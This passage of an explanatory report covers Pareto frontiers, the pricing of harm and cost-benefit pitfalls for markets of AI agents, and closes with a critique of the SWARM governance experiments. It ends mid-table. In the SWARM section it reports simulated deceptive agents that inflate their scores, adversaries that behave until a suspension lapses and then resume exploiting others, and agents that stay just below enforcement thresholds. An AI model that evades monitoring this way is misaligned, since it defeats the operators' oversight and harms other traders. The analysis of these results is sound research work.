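The limit method can also miss points. Suppose the analyst tries limits from 5 to 40 in steps of 5. No policy satisfies a limit of 5. Limits of 10 and 15 both give P5, 20 and 25 both give P4, 30 and 35 both give P2, and 40 gives P1. P6 never appears because the method selects it only at limits from 8 up to just below 10. The method can also return a dominated policy when two policies tie on surplus. If a seventh policy had a harm of 15 and a surplus of 82, it would tie with P4 under a limit of 20, and the search might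 return P4 even though the seventh policy does less harm for the same surplus. Choosing the least harmful of the tied policies solves this.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search starts with a varied set of policies and mostly keeps those that no other policy dominates. It creates new policies by altering and recombining the survivors' settings, simulates them, and repeats this for many generations. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) notes that one such search can in principle approach the whole frontier, whereas the other two methods need at least one search per point. An evolutionary search can also keep policies that lie in a dent in the frontier, such as P4. Only a policy that dominates P4 can exclude it, and none of the six does.

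However, the search is not guaranteed to find the whole frontier. It may miss the right settings, or most of the policies it finds may fall in one part of the frontier. It also takes many simulations, and a policy may be kept because its runs happened to turn out well.

Some evolutionary searches use a different kind of score. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses one to search for better harnesses, the programs that surround a language model, build its prompts and handle its output. The goals are code that works and code that is secure. The search uses the Tchebycheff score, which measures how far a candidate falls short of an ideal on each goal and counts only the larger shortfall. In the six-policy example, the ideal would combine the lowest harm, 8, with the highest surplus, 100. P4 falls short by 12 on harm and 18 on surplus, so its score is 18, the lowest and so the best of the six, even with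 equal weights.

### Measuring a whole frontier

Two searches may return different frontiers, with neither better everywhere. An analyst can compare them by hypervolume, which reduces each frontier to one number. With two goals, hypervolume is the area containing every combination of harm and surplus that at least one policy on the frontier matches or beats, bounded by a reference point chosen to be worse than every policy.

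With a reference point of harm 50 and surplus 0, the area consists of five vertical strips, each as tall as the highest surplus available at that level of harm.

| Range of harm | Best policy | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | P6 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 to 20 | P5 | 70 | 700 |
| 20 to 30 | P4 | 82 | 820 |
| 30 to 40 | P2 | 96 | 960 |
| 40 to 50 | P1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 3,560 |

P3 adds nothing to the hypervolume because P4 already covers its whole area. Without P4, the strip from 20 to 30 would be only 70 high, and the total would fall to 3,440. By missing P4, a weighted-sum search loses 120, or about 3% of the total.

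*Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a larger hypervolume can mean policies closer to the ideal, a wider spread of policies, or both. The number alone doesn't show which. The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at harm 50, P1 adds 40 to the total and P4 adds 120. Moving it to harm 100 raises P1's contribution to 240 and leaves P4's at 120. Analysts should therefore fix the reference point before they see the results.

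### Lucky points

So far the averages have been exact. Suppose instead that surplus varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, while harm has no noise. If the operator runs P3 and P4 once each, P3 shows the higher surplus about 44% of the time. After 100 runs of each, P3 still has the higher average about 8% of the time, and it then appears on the frontier. When results are noisy, whether one policy dominates another is a matter of probability, and *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats it that way. The bootstrap estimates such probabilities by drawing new samples at random from the runs already recorded.

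An operator who mistakenly picks P3 over P4 gets 2 less surplus and 8 more harm. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) proposes judging search methods partly by what a decision-maker loses when noise leads them to choose an inferior option.

The problem gets worse as the number of policies grows, because a search for the best results also selects for luck. Imagine 20 policies that all do the same harm and have a true surplus of 80. With 25 runs each, their averages have a standard error of 2, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 83.7. This overstates the winner's surplus by about 3.7, which is more than the gap between P3 and P4. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) describes this as the typical result of evolutionary search under noise. The policies found may be close to the true frontier, but their reported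 values are too good. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) shows the effect by rerunning the points on one such frontier. The new results for a point formed a cloud, and the value originally reported was a lucky outlier at its edge.

The remedy is to rerun the chosen policies with new random draws and report only the new results. In the example, the winner's average would fall back to about 80. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) points out that this check is just as necessary for a policy that a statistical model recommends but no one has simulated.

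Fresh runs still leave some uncertainty, which the analyst can draw as a region around each policy. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (2026) shows how to turn these regions into a confidence region for the whole frontier. With two goals, the regions can be boxes, made large enough that every box contains its policy's true values with, say, 95% joint confidence. The analyst then removes any part of a box that is worse on both goals than the worst corner of another box. If surplus is uncertain by 1.5 in either direction, P4's surplus could be as low as 80.5 and P3's as high as 81.5, so part of P3's box remains and the operator can't rule P3 out. If the uncertainty is only 0.5, P3's box disappears. Reducing the uncertainty from 1.5 to 0.5 takes about nine times as many runs.

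Xie and colleagues use a quicker rule. Before comparing assignments, they subtract one standard deviation from each assignment's estimated quality and add one to its estimated cost. An assignment with few tests then has to look much better than the others to be listed. A market operator could adjust its estimates in the same way, lowering surplus and raising harm.

### The AI Economist and its successors

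*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) drew wide interest to policy design with learning agents. Its simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a planner set income tax rates and shared out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error. The two goals were productivity, meaning total income, and equality of income.

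Compared with no tax, the learned tax raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. It also did better on both goals than two other taxes, one based on the American federal schedule and the other on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Of the four policies, only the learned tax and no tax were therefore on the frontier. The planner maximised equality multiplied by productivity, and the learned tax scored 16% higher on that measure than the Saez tax. Maximising this product gives one point for each setting and doesn't trace the curve between them.

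In a later version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) put the gain over the Saez tax at 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The planner did well even though high earners had learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. Scripted workers would have shifted income only if somebody had programmed them to.

Much of the work that followed kept the single score. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses the same simulated economy and the same product as its score. Language models then took over some of the roles. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets the taxes and gets a better result than the Saez tax. Karten and colleagues simulated 100 workers and found that their planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the US tax schedule, while a direct search over tax rates raised it by 114%. Their welfare measure gives more weight to people with low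 incomes, which fixes the balance between equality and output in advance.

Other researchers do produce a set of policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes JUSTICE, a climate simulation in which learning agents trade off global temperature against economic output. The survey calls the result an approximation to the frontier, not a full list of efficient policies. Because JUSTICE uses weighted sums, a policy in P4's position could be missing from the approximation.

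### Frontiers for systems of language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to use these tools on language-model systems. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, had an AI coding agent rewrite harnesses to improve accuracy and safety and to reduce the amount of text the model processes. Half of the safety score came from refusing dangerous requests and half from helping with harmless ones, so a harness that refused everything could not get a high score. In a market, the equivalent of refusing everything would be to eliminate harm by blocking every trade.

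Their search reached a hypervolume of 0.481, against 0.362 for a search that considered only accuracy. The accuracy-only harnesses added nothing to the combined frontier. Mukherjee and Tanjim searched on 50 examples per task and tested on 50 others, which protects against points that score well by chance, much as fresh runs do. *Harmony Harness* plots its frontiers on the tasks that guided the search, so some of those points may look better than they are. The MoMHa search also ranks candidates by a weighted sum, so it is prone to miss harnesses where the frontier dents inward.

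Using a product instead of a sum is one way to avoid this problem. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model to balance the user's welfare against its own, and finds that a product of the two usually gives a better frontier than a sum. A product can also rank P4 first of the six, as it does if the score is surplus² × (50 − harm).

These studies can compare the frontiers they found, but they usually don't show how much better the best possible policy would be. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) is an exception because it gives language-model buyers and sellers 160 bargaining tasks in which the largest possible joint gain is known. Its frontier plots the buyer's gain against the seller's, and a deal is on the frontier if their gains add up to that maximum. The agents reached agreement easily, but even the most successful model reached the frontier only 21.2% of the time. The surplus in a simulated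 market thus depends on how well the agents bargain as well as on the rules, so an operator who measured P1 to P6 with one generation of models would have to measure them again when traders switched to the next.

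## How to read a frontier, and common mistakes

The frontier in the six-policy example rules out only P3, which P4 dominates. It gives no reason to prefer any of the other five.

Being on the frontier is a weak reason to choose a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how software learns by trial and error, gives a two-player example whose frontier includes payoffs of (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7). At each of these points, neither player can gain unless the other loses, yet the totals are 9, 12 and 9. In the six-policy example, even a ban on all trade, which produces no surplus, would be on the frontier, because it would cause no harm and all six policies cause some.

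### The price of harm

Choosing among P1, P2, P4, P5 and P6 requires a price of harm, meaning the surplus worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. A stricter policy is better than a looser one when this price is above the exchange rate between them.

| Move | Surplus given up | Harm avoided | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P2 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| P2 to P5 | 26 | 20 | 1.3 |
| P5 to P6 | 30 | 2 | 15 |

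The price works like the weight on harm in a weighted sum, so the best policy changes at the same values: P1 is best below 0.4, P2 between 0.4 and 1.3, P5 between 1.3 and 15, and P6 above 15. At a price of 5, for example, P5 is worth 70 − 5 × 10 = 20, while P6 is worth 0 and P2 is worth −54.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to work out how much an operator's choice implies it values preventing harm. Suppose harm is a count of privacy leaks and a unit of surplus is $1,000. An operator who picks P6 over P5 gives up $30,000 to prevent two leaks, and so values preventing a leak at $15,000 or more, even if nobody at the company has named a figure. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) describes such weights as an "orientation" that identifies particular points on a frontier.

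No weighted sum selects P4, because no single value for a unit of harm is consistent with choosing it. Preferring P4 to P2 means a unit of harm is worth at least 1.4, but preferring it to P5 means a unit is worth at most 1.2.

An operator seldom needs to know the price exactly. *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to judging public spending and regulation, recommends calculating "switching values", the values at which the preferred option stops being worthwhile. Here 1.3 is the switching value between P2 and P5. If every plausible price lies between 0.5 and 1.2, people with different estimates of the price can still agree on P2.

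### Where prices come from

Governments have priced harm for decades. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials convert as many of a rule's effects as they can into money and subtract the costs from the benefits. The hardest effect to convert is usually the risk of death, for which they use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this $14.2 million figure, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department updates it for inflation and rising incomes.

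*The Green Book* says that such a number is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life, and that it should not be used for emergencies or rescues. It also argues that putting no price on the risk would treat human safety as worthless.

Health services often decide what they will pay for a given health benefit, then ask which treatments meet that price. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on new medicines, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length of life gained with its quality. A new threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year took effect in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). A drug that costs £64,000 more than the existing treatment and adds two quality-adjusted life years costs £32,000 for each one, which is within the new range but above the old upper limit of £30,000. For very rare diseases, NICE goes up to £300,000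 because medicines for very few patients are hard to develop and test.

These thresholds are policy choices rather than measured values. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the increase was the first formal one since NICE began work in 1999. NICE itself thinks the government should decide the level, since taxpayers fund the service.

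### Disputes over the price

Specialists who accept pricing lives in principle still disagree about the numbers. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the American method, responded that there was "no sound rationale" for this (cited in Federal Register, 2026). Income is another difficulty. Poorer people can pay less for safety, so a strict reading of willingness to pay would value their lives at less. Governments usually apply one average value to everyone, but *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) shows that the average does not always suit the poor. A low-income group that bears a large share of the cost may prefer a value based on its own income, because the average leads to more protection than the group would choose to pay for.

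The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026 and stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the change appeared in the preamble to a routine rule on turbines. The EPA had earlier estimated up to $77 of health benefits for each dollar spent on reducing fine particles under one proposed rule, according to Newsday. The agency now argues that such exact figures give the public too much confidence in how well the effects are understood.

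GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) presents both sides. The agency's press secretary responded that it still considers health benefits but doesn't give them a dollar value. Jeffrey Holmstead, a former head of its air office, noted that the law doesn't require a particular method and that some other EPA rules don't put a dollar value on health benefits either. The environmental lawyer Richard Revesz objected that the new rule still gives industry's costs in dollars, which makes the unpriced benefits easier to ignore. Viscusi, quoted by Planet Detroit, called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented".

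An operator who is unsure of the price of harm can express that uncertainty better with a range than by leaving the price out. If the operator believes the price is between 1 and 5, the six policies narrow to P2 and P5. An operator who leaves harm out of the sum picks P1, the policy that does the most harm, and P1 is the right choice only if the price is below 0.4.

Other critics object to trading harm for surplus at all. If the trade is allowed, a large enough surplus can justify any amount of harm, and the people who enjoy the surplus are often not the ones who suffer the harm. The alternative is to set fixed limits on some harms. *AEP* (2026), a paper on networks of cooperating agents, first discards all unsafe policies, then draws its frontier among the rest using goals such as usefulness and cost. Under a harm limit of 20, P2 would stay excluded even if its surplus were 1,000.

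Choosing a limit above zero still means trading harm against surplus. An operator who sets it at 10 instead of 8 has decided that avoiding 2 more units of harm isn't worth 30 units of surplus. British officials even derive a price from a limit, basing their value for a tonne of carbon dioxide on the cost of meeting the country's legal emissions targets. Limits make most sense for harms that nobody could compensate or reverse, and people who set one should still publish how much surplus is lost in the last step towards it.

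### Waste mistaken for a trade-off

An operator can blame safety for a loss of surplus that comes mostly from a badly designed rule. Suppose it tightens its rules, moves from P2 to P3, and gives up 16 units of surplus to avoid 2 units of harm. It might conclude that each unit of harm avoided requires giving up 8 units of surplus, and return to P2. But P4 would have avoided 10 units of harm for 14 units of surplus, or 1.4 per unit.

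The opposite error understates the surplus lost by making a market safer. An operator that moves from P3 to P5 loses 10 units of surplus and avoids 18 units of harm, or about 0.56 units of surplus per unit of harm avoided. Moving only to P4 would have avoided 8 units of harm and added 2 units of surplus. Going on from P4 to P5 loses 12 units of surplus and avoids 10 units of harm, or 1.2 per unit. If avoiding a unit of harm is worth 1 unit of surplus, the whole move looks worthwhile, but the step from P4 to P5 is not.

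An exchange rate between safety and surplus is therefore meaningful only when comparing two policies on the frontier. Replacing a dominated policy with one that dominates it is an improvement no matter how bad one considers the harm to be.

### Harm per trade and total harm

If 30 of 100 trades are bad and a new rule cuts the total to 50, with 15 bad, the harm rate is still 30%. An analyst who plots only the rate will report that the rule did nothing for safety, although it halved the number of bad trades.

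Suppose, as in the screening example, that a good trade gives the parties 2, and a bad one loses them 1 and harms outsiders by 2. The rule then cuts surplus from 110 to 55 and outside harm from 60 to 30, so surplus minus harm falls from 50 to 25. The rule prevented harm but gave up too much surplus to do it, about 1.8 for each unit of harm prevented. The unchanged rate doesn't show the drop in harm or the excessive loss of surplus.

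The rate of bad trades can also fall while total harm rises. If a market grows from 100 trades with 30% bad to 200 trades with 20% bad, the number of bad trades rises from 30 to 40. A buyer can use the rate to judge the risk of the next purchase, but the total matters to people outside the market because they suffer from every bad trade.

### Fines and taxes counted as losses

Taxes and fines lower the traders' profits, so a simulation that adds up only those profits will show every payment as a loss. Suppose the operator of a market with 60 trades introduces a tax of 1 per trade. Ten trades whose gains averaged 0.5 stop, and the other 50 continue. The traders lose 55, but 50 of that is tax revenue that somebody else can spend, so the real loss of surplus is 5.

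*The Green Book* classes taxes, penalties and fines as transfers and lets officials either leave them out or count them as both a cost and a benefit. The two methods give the same net result but different ratios of benefits to costs. If a tax transfers 50, has other costs of 5 and prevents harm worth 20, leaving out the transfer gives a ratio of 20 to 5, or 4. Counting it on both sides gives 70 to 55, or about 1.3. The net gain is 15 either way. A reader who compares ratios from two studies should check that both treat transfers the same way.

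Calling a loss a "transfer" can also hide it. In a comment on American rules for regulatory analysis, Equitable Growth (2023) objects to a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance. The official analysis listed billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a transfer to the federal government, in a separate part of the document. But people who go without food may fall ill or lose their jobs, and neither harm is a transfer. Likewise, in a market of agents, a fine that bankrupts an honest small seller prevents the trades that seller would have made later.

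### Outside harm left out, or counted twice

A welfare figure that includes only the traders' gains will favour the loosest rules. P1 has the highest surplus of the six policies, at 100. If harm is measured in the same units as surplus, subtracting it leaves P1 with 60 and P2 with 66.

Disputes over American emissions rules show how much the omission can matter. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants gives up about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, in addition to the lost climate benefits. On the car standards, Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis in which correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors turns the agency's projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion.

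Counting harm twice has the opposite effect. An analyst might plot harm on one axis and surplus minus harm on the other:

| Policy | Outside harm | Surplus minus harm | After subtracting harm again |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| P2 | 30 | 66 | 36 |
| P4 | 20 | 62 | 42 |
| P5 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| P6 | 8 | 32 | 24 |

P1 is no longer on the frontier because P2 beats it on both axes. Moving from P4 to P5 seems to give up only 2 for a 10-unit reduction in harm, or 0.2 per unit, when the true rate is 1.2. A reader who weights harm at 1 and applies that weight to the chart will choose P5, although P2 has the higher net welfare. The chart's numbers are correct, but the reader subtracts harm that the vertical axis has already subtracted.

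### The best tested and the best possible

If the operator of the six policies tries a new measure, perhaps a registry of agents' owners, and gets a harm of 12 with a surplus of 92, the new policy dominates P3 and P4 and has the highest score at every price from about 0.3 to 11. The hard choice between P2 and P5 would disappear, because it came from a short list of options and not from any necessary conflict between safety and surplus.

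*AEP* therefore distinguishes between the true frontier and the one that agents estimate from a limited number of interactions. An analyst can rarely find the true frontier but can sometimes calculate a ceiling. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) does this for a game in which players trade chips that each values differently. Predicting play exactly was too complex, so the study calculates an efficient allocation from the players' valuations and uses it as a benchmark for the agents' results.

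The screening example has a ceiling too. About half of its 100 possible trades are good, so an operator who could tell good from bad in advance would get a surplus of 100 with no harm. The best cut-off gets 56 − 16 = 40. No change in stringency can close that gap, because the operator lacks information. Spending money on better evidence might achieve more than tightening or loosening the cut-off further.

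### Traders who respond

The screening example also included a fine of 4 for each bad trade the operator detects, with half of all bad trades detected. Scripted agents, which keep trading as before, and adaptive agents give opposite verdicts on this fine:

| Case | Surplus | Outside harm | Fines paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 66.7 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Fine, scripted agents | 66.7 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Fine, adaptive agents | 56 | 16 | 16 |

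With scripted agents, the fine prevents no harm, and if the analyst also counts fines as losses, welfare appears to fall from 66.7 to 22.2. With adaptive agents, the fine does as well as the best cut-off. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* reports the first pattern for agents that don't adapt. Raising a charge for harm lowered welfare and left the quality of interactions unchanged, and the paper notes that this result is not a true frontier.

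Adaptation can just as easily weaken a rule. An operator that suspends ten cheats, each making three bad trades a month, expects 30 fewer bad trades a month. If seven of the cheats return under new names, it gets only 9 fewer. *The Green Book* warns of a similar "rebound effect" in energy policy, where households spend part of their savings from better efficiency on more energy, sometimes enough to cancel the saving. The direction of the error depends on the lever, so no standard correction can fix a frontier drawn with scripted agents.

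### Rare disasters

An average can hide rare but severe harm. A policy with the same surplus as P5 might cause no harm in 999 runs out of 1,000 and harm of 9,000 in the remaining one. Its average harm is 9, so it dominates P5, whose average is 10. An operator whose market could not survive harm of 9,000 should still prefer P5 if P5's harm stays close to 10 in every run.

An analyst who does 100 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster, in which case the chart shows no harm from the policy. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *The Green Book* cautions that confidence intervals and 90th-percentile costs often fail to capture such tail risks. Here, the 90th percentile of harm is zero even though the disaster is possible.

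More runs help only if the simulation can produce the disaster. A model of independent traders, for example, will not generate a panic. Analysts can instead simulate a crash deliberately. They can also report the worst outcomes, or the chance that harm exceeds an intolerable level, as a third measure beside the two averages.

### Who bears the loss

Total surplus also doesn't show how the surplus is divided. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites a University of Oxford study of more than 1.5 million Uber trips in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The same trips at the old prices would have produced the same total surplus.

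Distributional weights are one way to bring such differences into the sum. They count a pound as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. *The Green Book*'s weight for a group is

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3.

A group on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. Suppose a stricter rule costs small traders in the poorer group 10 and spares people in the richer group harm worth 15. Without weights, the net gain is 5. With weights, the cost becomes 24.6 and the benefit 6.1, so the rule causes a net loss.

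Hahn and Muller found that a proposed American limit on fine particles could likewise pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and fail a weighted one. They also found a flaw in the weights, which grow without limit as income approaches zero. A household on 1% of the median income would count about 400 times as much as one on the median. In their household-level data, 66% of the weighted net benefits went to the poorest 0.01% of households, a result they call the "dictator paradox". The US Federal Emergency Management Agency avoids the extremes by treating everyone below the 5th percentile of income as if they were at the 5th percentile, but the answer then depends partly on the cut-off.

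American practice is unsettled. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines 2023 guidance that allowed agencies to use income-based weights, and discusses the modelling and data problems that follow. The government has since rescinded that guidance, although a similar revised circular on federal spending was still in force when Robinson wrote *Guidance Is Not Enough*. *The Green Book* requires officials who use weights to show the unweighted result beside the weighted one, so that readers can see how much the weights change the result. Anyone publishing a frontier for an agent market could do the same with almost no extra work.

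### Questions to ask of a published frontier

- What does each axis count, and is harm a total or a rate per trade?
- Where do fines, taxes and the cost of enforcement appear?
- Does the welfare figure leave out harm to outsiders, or has the analyst already subtracted it?
- Is the policy in use today on the frontier, or could it improve on both measures?
- What price of harm would justify the recommended policy, and who chose that price?
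- Which levers did nobody test, and is there a ceiling to compare the results with?
- Could the traders change their behaviour, leave, or come back under another name?
- How bad were the worst runs, and could the simulation have produced a disaster at all?
- Who loses at the recommended point, and how much can they afford to lose?

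## Simulations with scripted agents: the SWARM experiments

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is an open-source program that simulates a small market of AI agents and lets the user adjust its enforcement settings. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (April 2026) used it to measure the welfare lost to enforcement. Its main result was that strict rules reduced welfare by 40% without making the market safer.

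The paper's more detailed results, however, show that suspending bad traders made the market safer, probably by enough to justify the lost trades. A transaction tax reduced surplus by more than it reduced harm. The most dramatic drop in welfare, from +262 to −67, comes from how the program counts harm.

### How SWARM scores a trade

SWARM doesn't label a trade good or bad. It gives each one a probability *p* of turning out well, which the paper calls a soft label. The program starts from four signals: progress on the task, the amount of rework, the number of rejections by a checker, and a measure of engagement. It combines them into a raw score *v*, with a weight of 0.4 on task progress and 0.2 on each of the others. According to Savitt (2026), in the documentation for the *SWARM* software, *v* lies between −1 and 1. The conversion to a probability is

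*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*)),

so a raw score of 0 gives *p* = 0.5 and a score of 0.5 gives about 0.73.

**Toxicity** is the average of 1 − *p* over accepted trades. For example, three accepted trades with *p* of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a toxicity of 0.3. According to the project's website, *SWARM*, anything above 0.3 is a serious problem.

The scale is narrower than it looks. Even a perfect raw score of 1 gives *p* = 0.88, so toxicity can't fall below 0.12. In one of the paper's robustness checks, honest agents had an average *p* of 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. A market with only honest traders would therefore already be close to the level that the website considers serious. (The same check gives adversarial agents an average *p* of 0.098, which is lower than the formula allows, so some of its settings must have been different.)

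The 2 in the exponent is assumed rather than estimated. If it were 4, honest traders behaving the same way would have a toxicity of about 0.11. The paper acknowledges this limitation and says that real use would require calibration against human-labelled outcomes.

The surplus and outside harm of a trade follow from *p*:

*S* = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻

*E* = (1 − *p*) × *h*

Here *s*⁺ is the parties' gain from a good trade, *s*⁻ is their loss from a bad one, and *h* is the harm a bad trade does to others. Four of the paper's seven scenarios set these to 2, 1 and 2, the same values as in the screening example. The two parties split the surplus equally, so each one's payoff is

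*S*/2 ± *T* − *C* − *ρE* + *wr*.

*T* is the payment from one party to the other, so it cancels when the payoffs are added. *C* covers taxes, audit penalties and forfeited deposits. *ρ* is the share of the harm that the program charges to each party. The last term rewards a good reputation, *r*, with weight *w*.

The main experiments vary five things: *ρ*, the transaction tax (a percentage of payoffs), the audit rate, and these two levers:

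- The suspension threshold is the level of recent toxicity above which the program freezes an agent, so a lower threshold is stricter. SWARM calls this a circuit breaker, although it shuts out one agent and not the whole market.

- Reputation decay shrinks every agent's reputation by a fixed fraction each round, so that agents have to keep earning it.

SWARM also offers deposits and a detector for collusion, but the paper doesn't vary their stringency.

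### The 40% headline

The seven scenarios differ in their mix of agents as well as in their rules. Honest agents do their tasks well. Opportunists put in less effort and ignore harm to others, deceptive agents inflate their scores without doing useful work, and adversaries try to do as much damage as possible. Each scenario ran for 20 rounds of 15 steps, five times with different random seeds. Four of them carry most of the paper's argument:

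| Scenario | Agents | Tax | Suspension threshold | Audit rate | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunist, 1 deceptive | 0 | none | none | 0.300 | 181.38 |
| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunists, 1 deceptive, 1 adversary | 10% | 0.35 | 25% | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| Red team | 4 honest, 4 adversaries | 5% | 0.60 | 15% | 0.308 | 110.12 |
| Threshold dancers | 2 honest, 3 cautious, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.353 | 354.80 |

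The paper's headline result compares the first two rows. Welfare is 40.2% lower under strict governance and toxicity is the same, so the paper concludes that the rules reduced welfare without improving safety.

But the rules aren't the only difference between these two markets. The strict one has an extra opportunist and an adversary, which lowers the honest share of traders from 60% to 43%. The rules may have kept toxicity at 0.300 despite this worse set of traders. The stakes are also higher in the strict scenario, where a good trade is worth 2.5 instead of 2, and a bad one loses the parties 1.5 instead of 1 and does outside harm of 3 instead of 2. The average trade in the strict market therefore does 50% more harm at the same toxicity.

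In the red-team scenario, the market shut down after an early phase of exploitation. Nobody traded after that, so welfare stopped at 110.12. Two of the four adversaries could adapt. After a suspension, they behaved well until their scores recovered, then went back to exploiting others. Savitt puts the tipping point between 37.5% and 50% adversaries and reports that adjusting the rules delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. This is a useful warning about the limits of enforcement, but it comes from very small markets, where 37.5% means three agents out of eight.

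Threshold dancers try to stay just inside whatever limit would get them suspended. The paper uses them to argue against fixed limits and describes them as operating just below a threshold of about 0.35. But the threshold in their scenario was 0.80 and average toxicity was only 0.353, so the scenario mostly shows what happens under a lax limit.

### One lever at a time

A fairer test keeps the agents and stakes fixed and changes one rule. The paper does this in four sweeps, all starting from the strict scenario. These are the most informative settings:

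| Change to the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
| No tax | 0.2936 | 136.15 |
| Tax of 30% | 0.3131 | 72.40 |
| Suspension threshold 0.20 | 0.3347 | 38.21 |
| Suspension threshold 0.50 | 0.3327 | 143.88 |
| Suspension threshold 0.80 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |
| No audits | 0.2985 | 111.89 |
| Audit rate of 50% | 0.2998 | 106.74 |
| No reputation decay | 0.2922 | 117.72 |
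| Reputation decay of 30% a round | 0.3032 | 108.16 |

The suspension threshold matters most. Tightening it from 0.80 to 0.35 lowers toxicity from 0.3265 to 0.2996 and welfare from 146.99 to 108.50. The drop in toxicity is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five seeds. It is about 8% of total toxicity, but if honest agents alone would produce a toxicity of about 0.258, it is roughly two fifths of the toxicity that the other agents add.

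Lowering the threshold further, to 0.20, makes both measures worse, probably because honest agents, at about 0.258, also exceed this limit and the program suspends them along with everyone else. Most of the trading would then happen before the suspensions take effect, while the bad agents are still active, which would explain why toxicity returns to roughly its level under the loosest threshold. The paper describes thresholds below 0.35 as sacrificing a lot of welfare for a minimal gain in safety, but its figures show no safety gain.

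Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 give identical results, apparently because no agent's recent record fell between them when it would have mattered.

Audits had almost no effect on toxicity. The paper suggests that their deterrent effect may already be at its maximum at low audit rates, or that the penalties are too small. The first explanation can't be right because toxicity is just as low with no audits at all. The paper's limitations include a simpler explanation: most of these agents follow fixed rules, so taxes and audits change their balances but not their behavior. This also applies to the tax result. Savitt describes the tax as a way to reduce exploitation at the expense of some welfare, but in the sweep it lowered welfare without reducing exploitation.

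Scripted agents can't test a rule that works by deterrence, but they can provide a reasonable first test of suspensions, because a suspension removes an agent whether or not the agent would have changed its behaviour. This holds as long as suspended agents can't come back under another name.

### The frontier in the sweeps

The four sweeps cover 19 different settings, and three of them are on the frontier of toxicity and welfare: no reputation decay (toxicity 0.2922, welfare 117.72), no tax (0.2936, 136.15), and a suspension threshold of 0.65 or more (0.3265, 146.99).

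The first two markets differ in toxicity by 0.0014, less than one standard error, but welfare is higher by 18 in the one without a tax, a difference of more than four standard errors. This leaves an operator with two real options, the strict rules without the tax or the strict rules with a loose suspension threshold.

The strict setting is not on the frontier, since dropping the tax raises welfare by 25% and, if anything, lowers toxicity. The paper is right that its strict setting wastes welfare, but the sweeps show that the waste comes from the tax. They don't support a general conclusion that stricter governance does not improve safety.

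Nobody tested a loose threshold with no tax. Removing the tax added 28 to welfare at a threshold of 0.35, and it would probably add something at 0.80 as well. If it did, the third frontier point would no longer be on the frontier. A full grid would have been easy to run, since the main experiments needed only a MacBook Air and running a hundred seeds with scripted agents costs little more than running five.

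### From +262 to −67

The fifth sweep charges agents for the harm they do to others. In theory such a charge should deter harmful deals, but in SWARM it appears to ruin the market:

| Share of harm charged to each party (*ρ*) | Toxicity | Reported welfare | Times the harm is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
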